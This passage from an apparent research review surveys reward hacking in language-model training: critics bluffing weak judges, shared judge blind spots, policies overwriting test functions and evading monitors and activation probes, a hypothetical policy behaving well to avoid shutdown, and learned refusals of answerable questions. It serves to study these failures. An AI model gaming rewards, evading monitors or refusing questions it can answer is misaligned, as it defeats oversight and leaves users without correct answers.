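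The critic's behavior fits this calculation. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and another told it to present the strongest case against every solution, but training led to the same behavior with both. The critic pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real.

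In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long responses. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. The generator learns nothing from a problem on which the judge rejects every solution. If a few solutions still win votes for reasons unrelated to correctness, training rewards the generator for whatever won those votes.

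Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse and led to similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, though the generator's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models leads by default to fooling the judge unless something restrains the players. The word limit is a crude restraint because some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

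A developer without an answer key would also struggle to choose a limit. They could see that the critic was winning nearly every debate, but not whether the solutions were wrong.

Even an honest critic might have trouble persuading the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and trained only the critic, using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have tended to stick with its initial assessment.

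### Better answers despite a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent experiments in which Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on math with a weaker LLM judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse.

These two results are compatible, because an unfair critic does not necessarily reverse the generator's incentive. For example, if the judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and 80% of answers are right, then only 35% of its verdicts are correct and MCC is 0.16. Youden's index J is still positive, at 0.15, and the average reward for a right answer is four times that for a wrong one. Training would still push the generator toward right answers, though more slowly. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a fall in MCC counts as reward hacking whether the judge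 has begun to accept wrong answers or to reject right ones. In their baseline, the judge began to accept wrong answers, which is more harmful to the generator.

Several differences could explain why the critic did more damage to the judge in Wells and colleagues' experiments. One candidate is the word limits, since Kenton and colleagues saw a similar takeover before introducing them, but they emphasize the difficulty of the problems instead. Wells and colleagues' starting policy could already solve most of the easier dataset, and the judge could grade most of it. A critic finds few real errors on such problems, so its reward comes mainly from bluffing.

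Kenton and colleagues believe this also led Wells and colleagues to handicap the policy by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the gain in accuracy might then have come from the policy learning to reason within the limit, which would not carry over to a policy that can reason freely.

### A game in which the critic cannot bluff

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* trains a critic in a setting where false objections are much less of a problem. The task is a simplified version of the word game CodeNames, with six good words and four bad ones. A policy based on Llama-2 7B gives a one-word clue, and a fixed program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed before the bad one.

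The judges are short programs with deliberate flaws. A *negligent* judge ignores two of the four bad words. A *biased* judge counts all four but halves the similarity between the clue and two of them. Both tend to score clues too high.

In one setup, the judge estimates the score from the clue alone. In another, the policy lists the good words it expects the guesser to pick, and the judge decides whether the guesser will pick them all. In a third, a critic trained alongside the policy can object that the guesser will pick a particular bad word before one of the listed words, and the judge only has to check these objections.

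To make the test harder, some runs gave the policy extra reward for fooling the flawed judge, measured against a flawless judge. The table shows the true score at the end of training, without and with this extra reward. For comparison, a policy trained on the clue alone by a flawless judge scored 3.29.

| What the judge considers | Negligent judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| The clue | 2.78 → 1.73 | 2.69 → 1.46 |
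| The clue and the listed words | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.76 → 2.38 |
| The listed words and the critic's objections | 2.95 → 2.87 | 2.60 → 2.40 |

The critic almost completely corrected the judge's negligence, because it could point out the bad word that the judge would have ignored. It did not correct bias, because the biased judge could look at the right comparison and still get it wrong. For language models, this suggests that a critic should help more with flaws the judge overlooks than with flaws it sees but misjudges.

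A reader's comment on the post explains why the critic did not come to dominate. The strongest objection names the bad word most similar to the clue, and that word also determines the true score. If the judge compares words correctly, no objection can make a clue look worse than it is. A natural-language critic has no such limit, so it needed a length restriction.

The policy still learned to game the setup by listing either no words or all six, because a critic is less likely to hit on a valid objection by chance when the list is long. The experiment shows more about how a critic can repair a flaw than about how often one would, because the code determined in advance which flaws each setup could cover.

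### Does the critic have to learn?

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues also used frozen critics, which gave results similar to the baseline's or worse. They conclude that training the critic together with the generator is essential. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found no clear benefit from optimizing the critic.

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n as a cheap substitute for training, as Gao and colleagues had done for a policy without a critic. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and up to 20 rebuttals of each critique, which cost about $500. A weaker open-weight model judged each combination with a single "yes" or "no", and its probability of "yes" was the score.

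A stronger critic then corresponds to selecting the critique with the lowest score from a larger number m, and a stronger generator to selecting the solution with the highest score from a larger number n. If J(a, c) is the judge's score for solution a after critique c, the procedure approaches

max over a of min over c of J(a, c)

as m and n grow. In other words, the generator looks for the solution that best survives the strongest attack. The advantage over a training run is that the researchers can strengthen one player while leaving the other unchanged.

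The main experiments used 28 questions that Sonnet found hard but not impossible: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in the formal language Lean. Without a critic, selecting more strongly by the judge's score lowered accuracy on the programming problems, though it raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. Adding an ordinary critic generally improved the selected solutions. Replacing its critique with the strongest of ten made no detectable difference on average.

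A follow-up comment on the post gives a possible reason. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, but searching the same number of critiques for the most damaging one added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Most of the benefit of extra critiques therefore came from making the score less noisy, as with a judge's repeated verdicts.

The most damaging critique can also be unsound. In one programming problem, a walker starts at the center of a tree with N arms of length M and moves to a random neighbor at each step. The program must compute the expected number of steps until the walker has visited every vertex. Sonnet guessed the formula NM(NM + N − 1). For two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6, but the correct value is 5, because the first step takes the walker to one end and reaching the other end takes 4 more steps on average.

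A weak critique tested the formula on this case, miscalculated the true value as 6, and concluded that the formula had passed. The judge gave the program a score of 0.59. The score fell to 0 when a strong critique used the same case, miscalculated the value as 4, and concluded that the formula had failed. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The strong critique's conclusion was right, but the judge rewarded an incorrect calculation. In training, such rewards would teach the critic that it can succeed by stating a number confidently, even if the number is wrong.

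Rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. The gains fit the explanation for Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. Arcadia Alignment prompted the critic never to concede, so every correct solution faced a false attack that a rebuttal could answer. The judge also had no room to reason, although giving it room changed the results little on the programming problems. This explanation does not cover the drop in accuracy on the proofs.

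The disagreement over whether the critic has to learn may be explained by how much the generator has been optimized. Best-of-20 has a KL divergence of only about 2.0 from the starting policy, and it selects solutions to each question separately, so it cannot learn a habit that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. A fixed critic may be good enough against the errors a policy already makes but fail once the policy has adapted to it for hundreds of steps. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method might miss small benefits, and that a learning critic might become useful only once the generator begins to exploit a fixed one.

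Kenton and colleagues' evidence for the opposite view is also thin, since they report the frozen-critic runs only as preliminary results. A direct test would be to train one generator against a frozen critic and another against a learning critic, with the same starting model, word limit and learning rate, until the frozen critic fails or training ends. If the frozen critic didn't fail, developers could avoid most of the difficulty of balancing the generator and the critic.

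## Combining judges, solving first and updating the judge

Training a critic is one way to stop a policy from exploiting the errors of a fixed judge. A developer can also combine several judges, have the judge solve the problem before it considers the policy's answer, or keep updating the judge as the policy changes.

### Ensembles of judges

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five proxy reward models instead of one. The researchers trained all five on the same comparisons and varied only the random seed. In some experiments, they mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human graders.

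They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose the five models score one answer 9, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and all give another answer a 4. The first answer wins on the mean, 4.2 to 4, because one model overrates it. The second wins on the lowest score, 4 to 3, and on the mean with the variance penalty, 4 to 1.3 with λ = 0.5.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, the gold-standard score did not decline when the ensemble used its lowest score or a variance penalty. It did decline when the ensemble used the mean and some comparisons were mislabeled. The ensembles' final scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with mislabeled ones. With PPO, using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced the decline but eliminated it only when combined with a small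 KL penalty.

Zhou built an ensemble from three models that were more likely to disagree: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. It accepted an answer only if all three did. The table shows the ensemble's verdicts before and after self-play, first with Qwen3-4B's own verdicts as the reward and then with the ensemble's. Qwen3-14B took no part in the training.

| Reward in self-play | Wrong answers the ensemble accepts | Ensemble's J | Wrong answers Qwen3-14B accepts |
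|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, run with the smallest effect | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 | 57% → 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, average of three runs | 44% → 65% | 0.32 → 0.08 | not reported |
| Ensemble, average of three runs | 41% → 73% | 0.36 → 0.06 | 56% → 85% |

In the first row, Llama alone accepted 57% of the wrong answers after training, so requiring two more judges to agree caught almost no additional wrong answers. The ensemble also rejected about 36% of right answers. Training on the ensemble's verdicts made the problem worse, because the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once while its accuracy stayed the same. The last row comes from 128 problems and the first two from 1,319, so small differences between the last row and the others mean little.

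Ensembles do better on errors that no policy has yet learned to exploit. Zhou had three judges grade wrong programs from an untrained policy. Individually, the judges accepted 26%, 45% and 60% of the programs, and all three accepted 16%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted only 7%.

### Why judges fail together

Zhou explains these results with a signal that all the judges share. Let s be how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let qᵢ(s) be the probability that judge i accepts it. If no qᵢ ever falls as s rises, and the judges' verdicts are independent once s is fixed, then

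E[q₁(s) q₂(s) q₃(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)] × E[q₂(s)] × E[q₃(s)].

The left side is the ensemble's false-positive rate, and the right side is what it would be if the judges erred independently. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 80% of those and 20% of the rest, for a false-positive rate of 50%. Three independent judges with that rate would all accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but these three all accept (0.8³ + 0.2³)/2 = 26%. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the ensemble's rate nearly doubles to 51%.

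The problem extends beyond unanimous votes. Zhou proves that under any rule where an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection, the ensemble almost always accepts an answer that every member almost always accepts. The proof does not cover the variance penalty, but the penalty would not help either, because when judges agree on a mistake, there is no variance to penalize.

The most doubtful assumption is that all judges share one sense of what is plausible. A judge that runs programs might reject exactly the errors that look most plausible to the others, and the inequality might then not hold. For the three judges tested, verdicts on wrong answers had correlations of 0.29 to 0.38, and all three judges accepted 581 of the same wrong answers, modestly more than the 497 or so expected by chance. Most of the failure came from self-play raising every judge's false-positive rate at once,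 which a shared signal would also explain.

Coste and colleagues probably got better results because they were dealing with a different kind of error. Small reward models trained on noisy data make many mistakes that depend on the seed, and comparing five models exposes those mistakes. The gold-standard score also could not reveal a flaw that the gold-standard judge shared with the ensemble.

### Judges that solve the problem first

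A judge can avoid relying on plausibility by committing to its own final answer and accepting the policy's answer only if the two match. If the policy's answer is wrong, a match means that the judge's answer is wrong too. Therefore

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − solving accuracy,

where solving accuracy is the share of problems the judge gets right among those the policy got wrong. For a judge that solves 93% of them, the limit is 7%. The actual rate is usually lower because two wrong answers also have to be the same.

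When the judge solves each problem first and its answer does not depend on the policy's, persuasive writing has no effect on the verdict. Over a fixed set of problems, the share of answers that are both wrong and accepted cannot exceed the judge's overall error rate, however long training lasts. The coverage bound discussed earlier, by contrast, loosens as the policy moves away from its starting point. Within the error-rate limit, the policy can still learn the judge's mistakes, just as it can learn the mistakes in a flawed answer key.

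Zhou tested the idea on answers from policies that had already learned to fool Qwen3-4B, again with Qwen3-4B as the judge.

| How the judge reaches its verdict | Wrong answers accepted | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the policy's answer | 90.6% | 1,319 |
| Scores it after an instruction to recompute and to reject if uncertain | 71.9% | 128 |
| Commits to its own answer first, with the policy's answer in view | 1.2% | 128 |
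| Solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer | 1.0% | 1,319 |

With 128 problems, 1.2% is about one wrong answer, but the larger test in the last row supports the result. That judge also accepted 97% of right answers. Llama-3.1-8B improved in the same way, with J rising from 0.08 to 0.91 when it had to commit to an answer first.

Zhou attributes the difference to *anchoring*, in which seeing an answer influences the judge's own solution. The 71.9% rate is far above the 7% limit, so the judge in the second row cannot have been comparing the policy's answer with its own independent solution.

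Some of the improvement may instead come from extra computation. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens. The judge that committed to an answer presumably had enough tokens to work the problem out, because Qwen3-4B committed to the right answer 97% of the time as a judge but got only about 20% of these problems right as a policy with its reasoning turned off. Giving both kinds of judge the same number of tokens would show how much committing to an answer contributes by itself. Either way, the judge's weights did not change, so the better labels came from how it used its computation.

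The labels also stayed accurate during training. In three runs of self-play with the blind solver's verdict as the reward, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which puts the false-positive rate below about 1%. With the ordinary judge, the rate reached 89%. When Gemma-3-12B was the policy and Qwen3-4B was the blind solver, the rate stayed near 0.5% in all three runs.

The solver prevented hacking, but accuracy did not improve in either experiment. Even the answer key had added little accuracy in runs this short, so only a longer run could show that these labels can train a better policy.

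### What solving first requires

The bound needs a final answer that can be matched exactly, such as a number. It doesn't apply to programs or essays, because two correct programs may look entirely different and two good essays almost certainly will. For programming problems, Zhou had the judge sketch an algorithm or write a full program before grading the policy's program. The table shows how far the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate when the judge chose the best of 16 programs.

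| Judge | Ordinary grading | After committing to a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 points | 64 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 points | 23 points |

The larger judge improved, but a large gap of 23 points remained. The smaller judge got worse because most of its solutions were wrong. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion one.

The judge must also be able to solve the problem. A judge that solves only 30% of problems would reject about 70% of right answers. In the math experiments, the judge was far better at the problems than the handicapped policy, the reverse of a weaker judge supervising a stronger policy. A developer with such a capable judge could instead train the policy on the judge's answers.

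### Retraining the judge on new answers

When no judge can solve the task, a developer can collect new labels on the current policy's outputs and retrain the judge. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this process. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold-standard reward model labeled them. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model, and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO.

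With the first proxy, the policy's gold-standard score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at high divergence. This held even when the proxy was trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, so fresh comparisons helped when the amount of data stayed the same. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Averaging the scores or weights of successive proxies worked no better than using the latest proxy, though ensembles came closer to the best method when the proxies had 160 million parameters.

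Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every setting. Restarting the policy from its original checkpoint each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold-standard score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. A better judge may therefore not repair a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one.

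*Cooper* (2025) updates the judge, a reward model, during training instead of between rounds. It reports that a policy trained against a fixed reward model collapsed around step 120, when its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58% to below 52% as its reward approached 1. With the updated reward model, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. The other policy had reached almost the same accuracy before it collapsed, so updating the judge mainly preserved the gain.

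Retraining the judge requires reliable grades from a source other than the policy or the judge itself. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold-standard reward model supplied them, but in practice people would have to keep grading new answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that rewards a model generates entirely for itself often fail to produce a reliable judge. It adds that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other may settle on a new form of hacking that is harder to detect.

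### Judges that share the policy's weights

A judge that shares the policy's weights changes with every update, but it isn't guaranteed to improve. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had Gemma-4 4B argue about moral dilemmas and judge its own arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic solver to check that no action could fulfill both duties in any of them. For every prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and compared all 28 pairs in both orders. If reversing the order changed the verdict, the pair counted as a tie.

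They trained on the dilemmas twice and then tested the model on other moral questions.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that change when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Correct morals chosen for fables | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Advice that accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Pairs of human-written arguments that the judge leaves undecided | 33.5% | 47.3% |

The policy became more consistent but less accurate, losing 3.1 points on fables (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8). The judge's reward most strongly favored words such as "must" and "should", and the policy learned to write firmer verdicts with fewer caveats. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt lowered the share of changed answers to 2.1%, further than training did, so consistency was easy to produce without better judgment.

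The same model became less consistent as a judge, leaving nearly half of all pairs undecided after training. On pairs it decided both before and after training, it agreed with human graders about as often as before. The loss of consistency would not have shown up in the reward, because in a tournament every win for one argument is a loss for another, regardless of how good the judging is.

These results do not show that sharing weights caused the problem. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran each version only once. They also never trained against a fixed judge, and one with the same preference for firm language might have produced the same policy.

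### Penalizing detected hacks

A developer can also keep the original reward and add a *monitor*, a second judge that looks for reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B on programming problems. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests, but it could also pass by replacing the function that ran them. Without a monitor, the policy learned this trick in all ten runs.

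One monitor, Qwen3-235B, read the program. Another was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. When either detected a hack, the policy lost 3 points of reward. Most runs still ended in hacking. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with random errors, did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

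The reward arithmetic shows how accurate a monitor with random errors has to be. Let c be its accuracy and s the share of problems the policy can solve honestly. The expected rewards are

- hacking: 3.5 − 3c
- an honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − c).

An honest attempt gets more reward than hacking when the monitor's accuracy, c, is greater than 1 − s/2, where s is the share of problems the policy can solve. With s = 35%, roughly the policy's level when hacking usually began, the monitor must be right more than 82.5% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the reward is 0.80 for hacking and 1.25 for an honest attempt. If the policy can solve half of the problems, the threshold falls to 75%. Easier problems also reduced hacking when there was no monitor, with only 60% of runs ending in hacking on the easiest set.

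A real monitor's accuracy falls as the policy adapts. With Qwen3-235B as the monitor, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labeled test cases from 5% to 21%. Wong and colleagues found that the monitor missed such hacks more often, but the correlations were tiny, so these additions explain little of its failure. Three judges not used in training also lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the resulting answers, compared with 43% for the monitor.

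Four judges had similar accuracy before training, but policies trained with GLM 5.1, a stronger monitor, solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3-235B. Using more computation to reason before the verdict made Qwen3-235B more accurate at the end of training but made GLM 5.1 less accurate, apparently because GLM 5.1 became more likely to accept comments that justified replacing the tests.

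Increasing the penalty reduced hacking but strengthened the incentive to evade the monitor. With a probe, the policy first used hacks that the probe already missed, then its internal activations changed so that the probe missed more. In 40% of runs under the harshest penalty, the policy ended up writing only incorrect programs. Dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them prevented the change in activations, but hacks the probe missed from the start could still become more common.

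Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks, using a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging answers, and easier problems. In medical chat, where the policy earned partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, hacking fell by 23 points compared with no monitor. In biography writing, where the policy earned more for adding facts even if some were false, hacking fell by 86 points, while the best probe reduced it by only 9. In both tasks, the researchers knew which hack to expect, although the judge's prompt described reward hacking only in general terms.

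*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) proposes a way to penalize hacks that nobody has anticipated. During training, a separate language model searches the answers that the current reward reinforces for signs of hacking and writes a new penalty for each pattern it finds. A judge applies the updated list to later answers. The monitor can therefore change without new human labels, but it can penalize only the hacks that the penalty-writing model recognizes. A made-up platform rule like the one that fooled gpt-oss-120b would be a good test of this limit.

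## What a policy learns beyond its labels

Even a judge that never makes a mistake can grade only the answers a policy writes during training. If two policies answer every training prompt identically but behave differently elsewhere, every judge gives them the same reward, so more accurate labels cannot favor one over the other. Which one training produces depends on the starting model, the learning algorithm and chance.

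### Right labels, wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that earned a reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. Training often included a bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than a random policy, although it could observe every penalty. Visiting the spheres in order and following the bot had earned the same reward in training, so correct labels could not distinguish between them.

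The paper calls this *goal misgeneralization*. A policy is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning would make it do the task well there. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the policy is capable of the intended task but its behavior is consistent with some other goal. The definition doesn't depend on what the policy represents internally. It also excludes policies that lose the capability, such as the agent that got stuck in one place when the researchers flipped its view upside down.

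The effect can also appear without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns. In the examples, the model asks the user for the missing values and then computes the result. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher often asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. The examples fit "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question" equally well.

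More varied training can rule out the unintended goal. In another experiment, an agent collected apples while avoiding monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were almost always present in 25-step episodes. Agents trained on these episodes kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone, while agents trained on 100-step episodes did not. But a developer has to know which kind of variety is missing, and measuring a judge's accuracy doesn't show this.

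Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce misgeneralization, so the examples do not show how common it is. The same is true of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where a policy trained with a fixed goal position goes to the old position after the goal moves. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) called the evidence "reasonably speculative". In language models, misgeneralization can be hard to distinguish from the effects of bad labels. InstructGPT, an early chatbot trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned from harmless questions to give informative answers, and then done the same for harmful ones. But its labelers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers directly.

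Shah and colleagues worry most about a policy that pursues an unintended goal and behaves well during training because it expects developers to shut it down otherwise. Its answers during training, and the labels they receive, would match those of the intended policy.

### Honest answers that taught hacking

A label on the final answer also doesn't record how the policy reached it. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether that matters. They gave the model programming problems along with some test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, a program has to *special-case* the wrong one by returning the incorrect value for that input, which they counted as a hack.

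Their recipe had three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini solved the problems under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers removed every hack, using a language model judge and then checking by hand. This left 146 honest solutions with their reasoning.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions with the system prompt removed, a change they call *re-contextualization*.

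They then measured hacking on other problems of the same kind. As controls, they trained with the system prompt left in and on data that contained only hacks.

| Training data | System prompt in training | Hacking after training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | kept | lower than before |
| Honest solutions | removed | significantly higher than before |
| Hacks | kept | slightly higher than in the row above |
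| Hacks | removed | highest |

The first two rows use the same solutions and correct labels, so the change of prompt must have caused the difference. The model learns to reason about the tests unprompted when the prompt is absent, whereas with the prompt it is following an instruction. It mentioned test cases in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was incorrect in 20%.

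A label on the program doesn't show whether the model planned to hack the test. In one training example, the task is to return the largest of three integers, and a faulty test expects 10 when the largest is 30. The model planned to satisfy the test by returning the first number in certain cases, but the program it then wrote always returns the largest. The program is correctly labeled honest, but training on this example reinforces a plan to hack that happened to fail.

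Another possible explanation is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even when the outputs seem unrelated to it. This works mainly between models that share a starting point, so the researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, removing the system prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. Subliminal learning alone therefore does not explain the result, though it may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was largest.

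### Objections to the perfect-labels experiment

One commenter suspected that the filter mostly removes problems that are easy to hack, leaving solutions to problems where the model at most talks about hacking. Training on those solutions would then push a model toward hacking. The commenter gave an 80% chance that keeping one honest solution per problem would at least halve the effect in other models. Azarbal and colleagues replied that they had already done this, sampling ten solutions per problem and keeping an honest one. They dropped a problem only if all ten were hacks, which would happen about once in 1,000 times for a problem the model hacks half the time.

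The commenter gave the same odds that removing traces with a stated intention to pass the tests would halve the effect. One author predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and 70% for the other models. When asked for random examples, the author sampled ten traces and found two clearly suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. If the suspicious traces cause the effect, a developer might prevent it by filtering on reasoning as well as answers. Several commenters proposed training on the programs without any reasoning, and the author agreed this would be a valuable experiment.

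Others asked whether the labels were perfect. The author replied that 146 examples are few enough to check many by hand, and that these checks had found two or three hacks the judge missed. The effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model picks one of two programs, so no judge is needed.

A more damaging objection is that the model in the third row of the table, which was trained on hacks with the prompt in place, may have learned to hack when told to. That would make it a poor baseline for unprompted hacking. The claim that training on honest solutions led to almost as much hacking as training on hacks is therefore weaker than it sounds. The objection doesn't affect the comparison between the first two rows.

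Turner took the result as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. One reader agreed that training on a written line of reasoning makes that reasoning more likely, but argued that the weights change in whatever way most easily produces the same text, which need not involve the computation that originally produced it. The experiment supports the claim about written reasoning but doesn't settle whether training also strengthens the hidden computation behind it.

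Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Their experiment used supervised fine-tuning with a deliberate mismatch between prompts, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't have. But GRPO with a label on the final answer usually gives every token in a response the same advantage, including the reasoning. If a policy considers a hack and then solves the problem honestly, even a perfect judge rewards the reasoning about the hack along with the honest solution.

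A judge could also grade the policy's reasoning. The author acknowledged that the results seem to favor this but called it a forbidden technique, since a policy penalized for stating bad intentions may learn not to state them. Another option is *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt permits the hack so that the policy associates hacking with permission and hacks less without it. *Steering RL Training* found that this gave modest protection during reinforcement learning, but it reduced performance and the results varied widely between runs.

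### What a policy inherits from wrongly rejected answers

The labels in that experiment were right, but the policy learned something they did not measure. A policy can also generalize from a judge's mistakes in a way the judge does not. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this in 814 training runs with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The policies answered short factual questions from memory. Judges of similar size estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing a reference answer. An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Each run used 750 questions and 120 steps of GRPO with a KL penalty. With a threshold of 50%, one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, and the policies learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore also ran stricter versions, including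 one where each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. After training with the strict Qwen judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, though none had appeared in training. It still answered questions about present-day capitals. It also retained most of the capitals it refused to give. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of them correctly.

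The training set contained only 17 questions about capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. It gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, which still fell below the strict threshold of over 98%.

To confirm that these few verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance copied another strict judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers.

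| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Unseen capitals Llama refuses | Unseen capitals Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The grader's strictness on other questions probably explains much of the first row. With a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the same 12 verdicts raised Llama's refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

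The reward may explain why just a few rejections matter. Refusing a question earns a reward of 0.5, while answering questions of a given kind earns, on average, the share of answers that the grader accepts. If the grader accepts all 12 correct answers and rejects the other five, answering earns 12/17, or 0.71. If it also rejects four of the 12 correct answers, the average falls to 8/17, or 0.47, and a policy that treats former states as one category earns more by refusing all questions about them.

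With the same threshold, a policy can learn to refuse one kind of question consistently even if the judge rejects only slightly more than half of the answers to it. The strict judges accepted 13% to 45% of correct answers about former states and 54% to 92% of those about present-day states, so the two groups fall on opposite sides of 50%. Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

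In the planted-error experiments of Egashira and colleagues, most systematic false negatives only delayed learning, because the policy found another way to give right answers. Here the policy can safely say "I don't know" instead. Once it does so every time, all the labels in a group are equal, and training no longer pushes it to try an answer. False negatives can therefore do lasting harm when they fall on one kind of question and the policy is rewarded for not answering it.

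### A loss that ordinary measurements miss

The strict judges changed which questions the policies refused, but not how many. Policies trained with these judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections. A developer watching accuracy and refusal rates would not have noticed the change.

Combining judges did not help, for much the same reason as in Zhou's ensembles. A majority vote of five judges still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the resulting policies refused 85% and 95% of the category. The problem also appeared when the judges were moderately strict. When each judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, two of four judges led Llama to refuse about 40% of these capitals, while the other two led it to refuse 7% or less.

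Yue and Vance found a second category that policies learned to refuse, questions about which country something is in. On 2,569 fresh questions, Llama policies trained with strict judges refused 83% of the country questions they had reliably answered before. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

All these judges gave a probability without reasoning first. A judge that reasoned might become more confident about Rome, so extra computation could remove this blind spot, but the experiments do not test that.

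### What did not transfer

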